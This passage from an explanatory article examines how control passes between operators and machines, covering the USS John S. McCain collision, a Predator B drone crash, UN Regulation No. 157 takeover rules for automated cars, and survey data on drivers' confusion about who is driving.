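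The figures for uncorrected errors are more worrying, because they show that a person can hear a wrong answer and let it pass. An analysis of 386 reports of errors between pilots and controllers found that expectation was one of the most common contributing factors. Pilots accepted the clearance they expected instead of the one the controller gave. The first officer of USAir 5050 may have done something similar, since he already believed the captain was steering when he heard the second remark.

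An air traffic controller may also give the wrong altitude, hear the pilot repeat it correctly, and fail to notice that it isn't the one they meant. In the cockpit, a tired instructor could say "I have" when they meant "you have" and still get a correct reply.

A controller who hears a correct readback usually says nothing, so the pilot can't tell whether the controller approved it or wasn't listening. The cockpit exchange should be safer in this respect because it ends with a spoken confirmation, although a pilot can recite that line without having listened to the reply.

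These radio figures don't measure how people perform in an emergency. Most of the recorded messages were routine, while the captains in the dual-input incidents thought they had seconds to act.

### Why accidents can't give a success rate

Accident reports show that unclear transfers can do harm, but we can't tell from them how often the exchange works, because successful exchanges aren't investigated.

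To judge from accidents whether the exchange prevents confusion, one needs to know how often pilots complete it on ordinary days, and neither the FAA's circular nor the accident investigations include that number. Suppose that investigators found ten accidents in which the pilots were confused about who was flying, and that in nine of them nobody had completed the exchange. (These numbers are invented.) If pilots complete the exchange in only 10% of all transfers, one would expect nine of the ten accidents to occur without it even if it had no effect. If they complete it in 90% of transfers, such accidents were 81 times as common per transfer without it.

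Even with that number, the comparison would make the exchange look more effective than it is. Pilots are most likely to skip it when something suddenly goes wrong, and those flights are more dangerous regardless of what the pilots say. Some of the harm attributed to skipping the exchange would actually be due to the emergency.

The individual cases show more about how transfers go wrong. The USAir captain's words had two meanings, the pilots of Air France 447 took control from each other without a callout, and the captain of the Virgin Australia aircraft took hold of the controls without immediately announcing it. In each case, a complete exchange would have addressed the misunderstanding, if there had been time for one. This supports the design of the exchange, but also suggests that getting people to use it under stress is the harder problem. Practice may help, but the accidents can't show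 how much.

After the Virgin Australia accident, the European regulator told the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) that better training should limit opposing inputs. The ATSB (2019) agreed that training would probably improve how crews respond to abnormal situations, but expected dual inputs to keep happening. The certification rules required the controls to be strong enough to withstand two pilots using them at once, but did not require designers to consider how this would affect control of the aircraft. The ATSB asked the regulator to review the rules.

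## What goes wrong when control passes between two stations on a ship or a drone?

In a training aircraft, both pilots' controls always work. On many ships and at a drone's ground station, software determines which console's commands reach the machine, and the wheel or lever on another console may do nothing or do something else. This makes it harder for two people to steer against each other, but control can also move between consoles without either operator feeling anything.

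Two accidents show what can go wrong. On the destroyer USS John S. McCain, steering moved to a station where nobody expected it. On a US border-surveillance drone near Nogales, Arizona, control moved to the station the pilot intended, but the transfer cut off fuel to the engine.

### How the McCain's crew lost track of the steering

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the McCain was entering the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, at about 18 knots. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the propellers from a touch-screen console on the bridge. A second station, the lee helm, was right beside him. The crew could steer the ship from five stations, including an auxiliary station called aft steering, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau.

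Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that in the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press buttons to transfer steering. In backup manual mode, any station could take the steering without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it. The software made "automatic offers" to the other stations so that sailors elsewhere could take over if an attack destroyed the bridge.

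At 4:36 a.m. the captain ordered backup manual mode. He had lost faith in the computer-assisted system after months of mostly false alarms. Soule notes in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the official findings, that other captains also preferred backup manual and that similar ships commonly used it, even though the Navy's written guidance gave a computer-assisted mode as the normal one.

At about 5:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while also adjusting the throttles. He ordered the crew to leave steering with the helmsman and give thrust to the lee helmsman. The table shows how control moved from station to station, based on the timeline in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017).

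| Time | Steering | Left propeller | Right propeller | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5:20:39 | Helm | Helm | Helm | The captain orders the split |
| 5:20:39 | Lee helm | Helm | Helm | Steering moves and nobody notices |
| 5:20:47 | Lee helm | Lee helm | Helm | The crew transfers the left propeller, as intended |
| 5:22:04 | Lee helm | Lee helm | Lee helm | The crew transfers the right propeller |
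| 5:23:01 | Aft steering | Lee helm | Lee helm | Sailors at aft steering take over |
| 5:23:16 | Helm | Lee helm | Lee helm | The helmsman gets the steering back |
| 5:23:27 | Aft steering | Lee helm | Lee helm | Aft steering takes over again |
| 5:23:58 | Aft steering | Lee helm | Lee helm | Collision |

The arrangement the captain had ordered lasted only 11 seconds, from 5:23:16 to 5:23:27. By then the McCain was turning into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

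No one has established who transferred control of the steering. The NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm probably took it by accident while the crew was transferring thrust control, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. Miller and colleagues report that all three sailors at the console denied touching anything that could have caused the transfer. The system's logs showed no malfunction.

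### Why it looked like a steering failure

The helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder against the current. When steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder returned to centre and the ship began to drift left. The helmsman turned his wheel a little each way to check that he had control, and the ship didn't respond. He then reported a loss of steering, as his training required.

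The ship's steering still worked, but the helmsman no longer controlled it. For two minutes and 22 seconds, control was at another station, where nobody was trying to steer. The effect was the same as a gap in control, but the cause was unusual. The lee helmsman thought steering was the helmsman's job, and the helmsman thought the steering was broken.

Both men's screens showed which station had control. According to Miller and colleagues, the label was a small box of green text, slightly larger than standard word-processor type, and neither man realised what it meant for them. The US Navy found that senior officers and others on the bridge didn't question the report of lost steering either.

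The first step in the ship's emergency procedure was to press the emergency override button at the console. The NTSB found that if the crew had done so, they would have regained the steering and likely avoided the collision. According to Soule, the helmsman thought the button would transfer control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was responsible for the ship's safe navigation, skipped the step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. She didn't know that the accidental transfer had moved the steering to the lee helm and put it in computer-assisted mode.

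The transfer of thrust also went wrong. The lee helmsman received control as intended, but the throttles, which had been linked for the helmsman so that adjusting one adjusted both, became separate during the transfer. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, and the right one kept turning the ship to the left for more than a minute.

Aft steering then added a left turn. The US Navy says that the sailor there took control without checking the rudder setting on his console, which was 33 degrees left. If so, this was another transfer in which the receiver didn't first check the new console's settings. The Singaporean report describes the same movement as a steering test.

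### What the Navy changed

The NTSB mainly criticized the Navy's oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (NTSB, 2019) also lists the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor, because the mode allowed an "unintentional, unilateral transfer of steering control".

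Three of the NTSB's seven recommendations concern transfers. The first was that destroyers with this bridge system use computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, which would restore the requirement for both stations to act. The second was to write procedures for shifting steering and thrust between all bridge stations, which the McCain's instructions lacked. The third was that sailors demonstrate such transfers before qualifying. The McCain's qualification standard hadn't required this, and the US Navy found that even the senior officer responsible for training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering between consoles.

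The US Navy also sent its destroyers new instructions on how to avoid losing control inadvertently. According to Professional Mariner, officials announced in August 2019 that mechanical controls would replace the touch-screen ones from the summer of 2020. Miller and colleagues describe the plan as installing physical throttles and simpler touch screens on new destroyers and 32 existing ones over seven years. Physical throttles should make it easier to see and feel that one propeller is set faster than the other. They would do little to help a helmsman who doesn't know that his wheel is disconnected. The new screens and the two-station rule matter more for that problem.

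### The Predator B crash near Nogales

The drone that crashed near Nogales on 25 April 2006 was a Predator B, a 36-foot unmanned aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection used for surveillance. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. A pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could switch control of the aircraft to the camera console.

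The pilot's console froze shortly after he took over from another pilot at 3 a.m. He told the agent he needed the other seat, and the agent got up and left the ground station. The pilot also phoned an instructor in a building across the ramp, although Customs and Border Protection had approved this pilot to fly only with an instructor in the room.

There was a checklist for the switch. It called for pilots in both seats, ready to switch back if necessary. It then listed five items for the console taking control:

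1. Turn on the stability system.
2. Set the ignition to "hot".
3. Match the lever that controls the fuel valve and propeller to the other console.
4. Match the speed lever.
5. Match the power lever.

The pilot didn't use the checklist, and later said he had been in a hurry. He remembered checking the first two items, the stability system and the ignition, but he didn't do the third, which was to match the levers. On the camera console, the lever in that item adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. When the same lever controls an aircraft in flight, the middle position turns the fuel off.

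He switched consoles at 3:32:57, and the engine stopped. Four seconds later an engine-out warning appeared on a lower screen, among several other highlighted warnings. An audible warning also sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant the loss of a satellite link. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, adds that the pilot's main display didn't show engine data after the switch, because a camera operator had no use for it.

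The pilot saw the drone losing height but didn't know why, and the technician recalled him saying that the second console had frozen too. They shut down the ground transmitter to start the drone's lost-link routine, which was supposed to make it climb to 15,000 feet and fly a preset course until somebody regained contact. But without engine power it could only glide. It sank too low for the radio link to reach it and crashed within 100 yards of a house. No one was hurt.

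The second console had been working all along, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly. A US Coast Guard crew had done that in July 2004, when the engine of a very similar drone stopped after they switched operating positions.

The McCain's helmsman thought that the steering had failed, but he had no control authority. The Nogales pilot had control authority and mistakenly thought that his console had failed. Both men moved the controls and saw no useful result, but the correct responses were nearly opposite. The helmsman needed to find out which station had the steering, while the pilot needed to stay at his console and move a lever forward.

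### What the rules require

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main international treaty on ship safety, sets rules for remote control of a ship's propulsion. Only one location may have control at a time, and each location must have an indicator showing which one has control. Transfers between the bridge and the engine spaces can be made only from the engine spaces. The system must also prevent transfers from significantly changing the thrust.

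SOLAS generally exempts warships, and these rules cover propulsion, not steering, so they didn't bind the McCain. They are still a useful standard for judging it. Only one station controlled its steering at a time, and its screens showed which one. A crew can therefore have a single controller and an accurate indicator and still not know who is steering. The treaty also lets several linked control positions count as one location. An indicator that named only the location would have correctly shown "bridge" whether the helm or the lee helm had the steering, so the crew couldn't have used it to tell which station had control.

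The rule against a change in thrust is more relevant to both accidents than the rule about a single location. On the McCain, the rudder moved to the centre when steering control changed stations, and the throttles separated when thrust control did. At Nogales, the drone's engine stopped when control changed stations. In both cases, the transfer changed the machine's behaviour before the new controller had decided to do anything.

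For drones, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, defines a handover as passing piloting control from one remote pilot station to another. It advises that only one station should be in control at any moment. Pilots follow the same principle, but it would not have saved the Predator B, because only one console was controlling it throughout. A handover between distant stations also requires agreed messages between them, which drone software standards partly cover.

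The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for SOLAS, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships, including those controlled from shore. Its safety committee agreed a timetable in June 2025 under which a voluntary version was due for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory one would take effect in January 2032. IMO working groups had already agreed that a human master must be responsible for every such ship, though not necessarily on board. This principle settles who is in command but, as in a cockpit, leaves open who has the controls. A master on shore would have even less chance than the McCain's captain of seeing who was steering.

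### Would the pilots' exchange have helped?

Neither transfer looked much like the exchange that pilots use.

| Step in the pilots' exchange | The McCain's steering | The Predator B |
|---|---|---|
| The giver offers control | The software made a standing offer to every station, and no person made one | The pilot decided to switch, so he was both giver and receiver |
| The receiver accepts | Somebody probably selected steering at the lee helm by mistake | The pilot switched consoles deliberately |
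| The giver confirms | The helmsman did nothing and didn't know that he had lost the steering | Nobody sat at the first console to confirm anything |
| Someone checks that the receiver has hold of the controls | The lee helmsman didn't know that there was anything to check | The pilot didn't match the levers |

On the McCain, a spoken exchange alone might not have prevented the accident. The sailors could have said "You have the thrust", "I have the thrust" and "You have the thrust", and meant it, while the steering moved as well. Nobody would have mentioned steering, because nobody intended to transfer it. The captain was splitting the controls, as the captain of USAir 5050 had tried to do, and the pilots' wording isn't designed for transferring only some of the controls.

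A better spoken check would have had each sailor read out what his own screen showed he controlled. The lee helmsman would have had to say that he had the steering, and the helmsman would have objected. The same check would have helped after the helmsman reported the failure. In the US Navy training squadron described earlier, a pilot who is unsure who has the controls keeps flying and checks. The McCain's officers instead started switching steering equipment and sending people to aft steering, which moved control again before anyone had worked out which station had it.

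Adding an acceptance step at the receiving console would have achieved nothing, because selecting a control there was in effect already an acceptance, and the software couldn't distinguish a deliberate selection from a slip of the finger. The missing step was a confirmation by the helmsman, who was giving up control. In computer-assisted mode, the helmsman would have had to press a button before losing the steering, which would probably have stopped the accident at 5:20:39. The accident would then have required a second slip. For example, a helmsman who expected to hand over the thrust could have pressed the button without reading that it said "steering". Pilots make a similar mistake on the radio when they hear the clearance they expect instead of the one given.

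The US Navy has a good reason to keep some form of one-sided takeover, because nobody on a destroyed bridge can press a button. Flight instructors also need to take control one-sidedly, but they announce it, and an Airbus automatically announces when a pilot takes priority. A similar warning at the McCain's helm wouldn't have prevented the transfer, but it would have shown the helmsman within seconds that his wheel was disconnected, not broken. The crew had more than three minutes before the collision, so a prominent display would very likely have been enough to prevent it.

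The pilots' three lines would have been almost useless at Nogales, because there was no doubt about who was flying. A second pilot could have answered "I have the aircraft" with the fuel lever still in the wrong place. The rest of the procedure, in which two people compare the consoles before the switch, could have helped. Customs and Border Protection expected the technician to take the co-pilot's part. He was in the room and advised the pilot to switch, but he never took the other seat. The pilot's training may partly explain this, since according to his records he hadn't completed the modules on handovers, either on the ground or in the air.

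An accept button on the second console wouldn't have helped either, because the pilot would have pressed it. After the crash, somebody proposed that the system should block a transfer while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This is probably the strongest remedy for this accident, because it would require the pilot to match the levers, the step he skipped, before control could switch. The NTSB couldn't judge the proposal because Customs and Border Protection and the manufacturer hadn't released the design details.

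Such a block also has to work when one console has frozen, which is when a pilot is most likely to need the other one. If the system can't read the frozen console's levers, it must either refuse a transfer the pilot urgently needs or allow it without the check. As a sensible compromise, the system could show the pilot what each lever on the new console is about to do, with "fuel off" displayed prominently, and require a separate, deliberate action to go ahead.

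A better display after the switch might have saved the aircraft even without a block. The engine-out warning was on the screen for about two minutes before the ground station lost all data from the drone. A distinctive alarm or a large message that the engine had stopped would have given the pilot a reason to check the levers before he gave up on the console.

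## Does an automated car complete an exchange before it gives up control?

An automated car that prompts its driver to take over completes most of the pilots' exchange. The prompt serves as the offer, and the car keeps driving until its sensors detect an acceptance, but the only confirmation may be a symbol disappearing from the dashboard. If the driver takes over unprompted, there is no offer, and a firm turn of the wheel is enough to take control.

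This sequence comes from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These Level 3 systems steer and control speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes. The regulation first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a revision in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), a listing on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises four later supplements. They concern matters such as data recording and lane changes, not the steps of a takeover.

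### How the car makes the offer

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The car also issues a request if the system fails, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

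The takeover request includes a picture of hands and a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's screens stops immediately, though the rule doesn't cover the driver's phone. Within four seconds the request must intensify and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel.

During a takeover request, the system keeps driving. It may slow down but shouldn't normally stop. The request ends only when the driver switches the automation off or the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop for when the driver doesn't respond. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting this manoeuvre, but may start it immediately after a severe failure.

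The FAA has a similar rule for student pilots, who must keep flying until the instructor claims the controls. As long as the car still works, having it drive until the driver takes over prevents a gap in control when the driver misses the request.

The car also has to check beforehand that somebody is there to receive an offer. At least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, must have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. This is a modest check of the driver's fitness to take over, since somebody absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head.

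### What counts as an acceptance?

A driver has to use the controls to accept a takeover, and speaking or looking at the road isn't enough. An action's effect can depend on whether a takeover request is under way.

| Driver's action | No request under way | Request under way |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the road without touching anything | Automation continues | Automation continues |
| Takes hold of the wheel and looks at the road | Automation continues | Automation ends |
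| Holds the wheel and steers firmly | Automation ends | Automation ends |
| Holds the wheel and overrides the car's speed with a pedal | Automation ends | Automation ends |
| Presses a pedal without holding the wheel | The car issues a request and keeps steering | The request continues and the car keeps steering |
| Switches on the indicator | The car issues a request | The request continues |
| Presses the off button while in control of the steering | Automation ends | Automation ends |

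The regulation includes several protections against accidental acceptance. The off button must require something like a long press, a double press or two simultaneous presses. The car must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering at that moment, for example by putting the button on the wheel. A turn of the wheel counts only if it exceeds a set force and duration. The manufacturer chooses these thresholds and justifies them to the approval authority's testers. The thresholds must vary with how attentive the driver is. The McCain's console probably lacked this kind of protection.

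The least demanding way for a driver to accept control is to take hold of the wheel in response to a request. The car must also determine that the driver is attentive, but any one of three signs is enough: looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving the head mainly towards the driving task.

A driver could easily do all this without meaning to accept control. Suppose an alarm goes off, and the driver puts a hand on the wheel and looks up to find out what is wrong. The car's sensors register the hand and a gaze at the road, so the automation ends, while the driver may still be working out what the alarm means. The regulation says the driver must have taken hold "as a response" to the request, but a sensor can't detect why somebody touched the wheel. If the driver didn't mean to accept, ending the automation leaves a gap in control.

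The wording is also unclear about drivers who are already holding the wheel when the request begins. Because they didn't take hold in response to it, a cautious designer would require another action, such as a small turn of the wheel, but a less cautious one might end the automation almost as soon as the request appeared.

### Does the car confirm that it has let go?

While the automation is on, the regulation requires the car to display a symbol, such as a steering wheel with an "A" or the word "AUTO", and a second indication close to the driver's view of the road. When the automation ends, the car must give a visual warning signal, which the regulation defines as the disappearance of the symbol or of the instruction to take over. The car must also make a sound, unless the driver has just answered a takeover request that included a sound.

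After an ordinary handover, then, the only confirmation may be a light going out. The sound is probably left out because the driver has just heard an alarm and might mistake another beep for more of it. Still, it is odd that a driver who takes over unprompted, and presumably meant to, gets a sound, while one whose acceptance the car has inferred from a hand and a glance may not.

In a car, the confirmation can also alert a driver who accepted control without meaning to. That driver doesn't expect the automation to end, and people don't easily notice when something disappears unexpectedly. The indicator near the driver's line of sight should be much more noticeable than the small green label on the McCain's screens, but a positive message, displayed or spoken, that the driver is now in control would be safer.

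The transfer in the other direction, from driver to car, is closer to a complete exchange. The driver offers control by a deliberate action. The system accepts only if seven conditions hold, including a belted and available driver, a suitable road and a working data recorder. A lit symbol then shows that the car has accepted, which gives the driver a positive signal to wait for before letting go. If the system is unavailable, a visible notice shows that it has refused.

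The car must keep a record of each activation, deactivation and takeover request, with the cause. This would settle many disputes like the one between the pilots of USAir 5050. But the clock need only be accurate to within a second either way, and the USAir aircraft swerved less than three seconds after the disputed remark. The listed causes of deactivation are the off button, steering, braking and accelerating. A driver who took hold of the wheel and looked ahead has no separate entry, though this is the form of acceptance most open to dispute.

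### A motorway exit in seconds

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h in the lane nearest the exit, and its automation must end at the start of the slip road. It issues a takeover request 700 metres before that point, which is 21 seconds away at its current speed. If nobody responds, it brakes at a steady 2 metres per second squared, half the maximum that the regulation normally aims for. The speed, distance, braking rate and moment when the driver responds are illustrative, but the four-second and ten-second limits come from the regulation.

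| Time since request | The driver answers | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The picture and sound start and the driver's film stops | The same |
| 4 s | The request has become more insistent and the driver can feel it | The same |
| 5 s | The driver takes hold of the wheel and looks ahead. The automation ends and the symbol goes out, 533 m before the exit | The car keeps driving |
| 10 s | The driver is driving | The car starts to brake and switches on its hazard lights, 367 m before the exit |
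| 13 s | The driver is driving | The car may begin to move to the hard shoulder, at about 98 km/h |
| 21 s | The driver reaches the exit | The car is still braking |
| 26.7 s | The driver has left the motorway | The car stops, 89 m before the exit |

The driver who answers after five seconds has another 16 seconds before the exit. That's enough time to realize they're wrong about who is driving, if the car drifts or they notice that the symbol is missing. It may or may not be enough time to become fit to drive. The ten-second minimum limits how soon the car may stop waiting, but it doesn't show that people are ready within ten seconds.

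A manufacturer could have the car issue the request much later. With braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 333 metres for the ten-second wait and 139 metres to stop, a total of 472 metres. It could therefore issue the request about 14 seconds before it would reach the exit at full speed. A driver who took nine seconds to answer would then have only about five seconds left before the exit.

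If the driver doesn't respond to the takeover request, they can still take over at any point while the car is stopping. Once the car is stationary, the automation switches off, the hazard lights stay on and the car won't move again without manual input. At that point nobody is controlling it. This gap is fairly safe on a hard shoulder, but the car may stop elsewhere. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, but it should do so only if that reduces the risk. In heavy traffic, the safest available stop may be in a live lane.

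### What happens when the driver acts first?

Now suppose there is no exit and no request, but the driver looks up, sees a ladder lying in the lane, grabs the wheel and swerves. In this override, the automation ends once the turn passes the manufacturer's threshold. The symbol then goes out, and a sound follows. If the threshold included half a second of sustained force (another illustrative figure), the driver and the automation would both be steering for about 17 metres at 120 km/h.

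This short overlap results from protecting against accidental nudges. The problem is worse for a flight instructor, because a frightened student may hold on to the controls, whereas the automation normally gives way as designed.

There are two exceptions. During an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking to avoid a crash, the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or ignore driver input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision. These exceptions qualify the statement in the regulation's introduction that the driver can override the system "at any time".

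Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since a driver who has just looked up from a film might swerve into a lorry. But for a moment, turning the wheel doesn't have its usual effect. The McCain's helmsman took the same experience for a steering failure. An emergency manoeuvre must at least come with a visual signal. The car must record that it suppressed the driver's input, but the regulation doesn't list the suppression among the information for the driver.

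Braking causes a different problem. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the braking takes effect, but the car keeps steering and issues a takeover request. The driver then controls the speed while the car controls the direction, a split much like the one the captain of USAir 5050 attempted. Taking the wheel in response to the request would end the split, but experiments are needed to find out whether drivers realise in the meantime that the car is still steering.

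### What may stay on afterwards

After the automation ends, the car must not switch by itself to any function that continuously steers or controls speed, such as lane centring. The driver has to turn such a function on separately. Safety systems that act only in an emergency, including automatic emergency braking and stability control, must stay on.

Two industry groups, CLEPA for parts suppliers and OICA for car makers, tried to relax this rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020) summarises their proposal to let continuous steering or speed control start automatically after a takeover. Steering help might be useful to a driver who takes over in a bend, but it would also hide the transfer. If the car kept following the lane, it would behave much as it had a moment earlier, and a driver who missed the symbol disappearing would have few other signs of the transfer.

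A mistake would matter because responsibility differs. Under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, such systems never replace the driver, so responsibility for control doesn't transfer. A driver who looked away again would be neglecting a job they already had. The 2023 text of Regulation No. 157 kept the ban.

One kind of gradual release is allowed, in which a corrective steering function stays active after the takeover and fades out to get the driver used to steering again. This probably makes the first seconds smoother, but it also means the symbol can go out while the car is still influencing the steering.

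### The research behind the idea

The principle that a car should keep control until the driver has taken over is older than the regulation. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated driving, called it "interlocked transitions". An interlock blocks one action until another has happened, so the automation can't give up control until there is evidence that the driver has taken it.

A later European project, i-GAME, prepared a competition in which teams' automated cars had to form and merge convoys. In *Protocol for the transition of control*, van Nunen, García-Sol and colleagues (2015) described seven steps for ending automated driving on a highway:

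1. The driver presses a button to ask for control.
2. The car drops back from the vehicle in front.
3. Once the gap is large enough, the system sends a "take over" message to the display.
4. The display shows the message and a sound draws the driver's attention.
5. The driver steers or uses a pedal.
6. The automation switches off.
7. The display shows that the controller is disabled.

This is a fuller exchange than the minimum in Regulation No. 157, because it ends with a positive message rather than the absence of one. It also prepares the car for a human driver by widening the gap to the car ahead. Automated cars that communicate by radio can follow each other more closely than people safely can. At 80 km/h, the 0.3-second gap that the protocol uses as an example elsewhere is about 7 metres, while the two seconds suggested for the handover would be about 44 metres. The Nogales pilot skipped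 the same kind of preparation when he changed consoles without matching the levers. Regulation No. 157 has a smaller equivalent, requiring the car to operate the wipers, demisters and lights that a driver would need on taking over.

The i-GAME steps don't cover a driver who fails to respond to the "take over" message. That omission is understandable, since the driver has just asked for control and is supposed to be watching the road throughout. In a Level 3 car, the driver may not have asked for control and may not be watching the road, so the car needs the minimal risk manoeuvre.

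In an emergency, the i-GAME protocol gave each control a different effect. Braking switched off both the automatic steering and the speed control. Steering switched off only the automatic steering, and the accelerator overrode the speed control only while the driver pressed it. A driver who swerved around an obstacle would therefore have to remember that the speed control was still on. Van Nunen and colleagues assumed at least two people in each car, so that a passenger could monitor the system while the driver watched the traffic, but an ordinary car may have no passenger. Regulation No. 157 has a simpler rule for steering, because a firm turn of the wheel normally ends all the continuous automation.

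### The rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a broader regulation, No. 185, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). No. 185 also covers cars that need no driver. A parallel global technical regulation, No. 26, is for countries under a separate treaty, including the United States.

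Regulation No. 185 isn't yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the official United Nations treaty notice (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. With the global technical regulation, by contrast, each country is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, or to give written reasons why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator.

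Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that both texts require cars to manage transitions between automated and manual control. But they rely mainly on a safety case, a documented argument by the manufacturer that its system is safe, instead of fixed test procedures. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers would presumably have to justify their own timings under that draft, whereas Regulation No. 157 specifies four and ten seconds.

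Sidley also quotes a rule that the system must give "immediate feedback to indicate success or failure" when a user tries to activate it. This is a proper reply to a driver who is offering control to the car, and it's more explicit than the disappearing symbol that Regulation No. 157 accepts when control passes from the car to the driver.

The draft of Regulation No. 185 allows for more places where an attentive person might look. Its wording, agreed in May 2026, refers to gaze towards "the driving task relevant area". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises proposed guidance that divides this area into zones, namely the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. The user might need to have looked at only one zone or at several, depending on the system and the situation.

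Regulation No. 157 counts looking at the road ahead or the mirrors as attention, but it doesn't list the instruments. Including them makes sense for checking whether the driver has seen the request, which may appear there. Looking at them is poor evidence that the driver has seen the traffic, though. Requiring the driver to look at the display and then at the road would give some evidence of both. The guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest planned date for its adoption.

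Motorway systems may eventually move from the old regulation to the new one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a change that would stop Regulation No. 157 from applying to a lane keeping system approved under the broader rules. Manufacturers would have more freedom to design better handovers, including ones with a real confirmation, but their designs could also differ more from each other. Drivers who rent or share cars need one takeover routine that works in every car, much as Navy pilots need one word for the controls.

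## Do drivers know who is driving after they intervene?

Many drivers don't know who is driving after they intervene, particularly when they take back only part of the driving. Level 2 assistance usually combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, with lane keeping, which helps with the steering. Braking, steering or accelerating may switch off both functions, one or neither, depending on the car.

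Kim's doctoral thesis, *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (2024), compares the owner's manuals of nine cars. The table shows what happens in two of the cars when both functions are on.

| Driver's action | Tesla Model 3 (2023 manual) | Volvo XC90 (2022 manual) |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Both switch off | Both switch off |
| Turns the wheel | Lane keeping switches off, cruise control stays on | Both stay on |
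| Presses the accelerator briefly | Both stay on | Both stay on |
| Keeps the accelerator pressed for a long time | Both stay on | Both switch off |

Braking cancels cruise control in all nine cars, but cancels lane keeping in only five. In the Honda HR-V, for example, a driver who brakes takes over the speed while the car keeps helping to steer. Experience with one car can therefore mislead a driver in another. Regulation No. 157 avoids some of this confusion in Level 3 cars, where a firm turn of the wheel normally ends all the continuous automation.

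### What do drivers expect to happen?

*Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey of 838 licensed drivers, most of them American or British. About half had used adaptive cruise control and a third lane keeping. In six of the seven situations described, the driver brakes, steers or accelerates in a Level 2 or Level 3 car. In the seventh, a Level 3 car asks the driver to take over. Respondents said who they expected would mainly control the steering, distance and speed afterwards. The table gives the share who answered "the driver".

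| Situation | Steering | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes, Level 2 | 77% | 85% | 87% |
| Driver brakes, Level 3 | 52% | 74% | 83% |
| Driver steers, Level 2 | 94% | 47% | 46% |
| Driver steers, Level 3 | 85% | 43% | 43% |
| Driver accelerates, Level 2 | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| Driver accelerates, Level 3 | 41% | 67% | 82% |
| Car requests a takeover, Level 3 | 94% | 93% | 93% |

(For steering after accelerating at Level 2, the paper's text gives the 56% to the car, but its chart and statistical model both give it to the driver.)

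The survey has no overall error rate because the right answer depends on the car, but two of the Level 2 results can be checked against the nine manuals. Steering doesn't cancel the cruise control in any of the nine cars, so the 46–47% who expected steering to give them control of speed and distance were wrong for all nine. Braking cancels it in all nine, so the 13% who thought the car would still control its speed and the 15% who thought it would still keep its distance were also wrong.

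The rarer mistake, in which a driver brakes and then wrongly believes the car is keeping its distance, is probably the more dangerous because neither the driver nor the car is maintaining the gap ahead. A driver who wrongly believes they have taken over the speed may be surprised when the car accelerates, but the car is still maintaining the gap.

Few respondents seemed to know that they were guessing, as fewer than 3% on average chose "I don't know". They expected a Level 3 car to stay in charge more often than a Level 2 car. 23% said they wouldn't keep their hands on the wheel after turning it in a Level 3 car. But 85% said the driver would be steering at that point, so some respondents must have expected to steer without their hands on the wheel.

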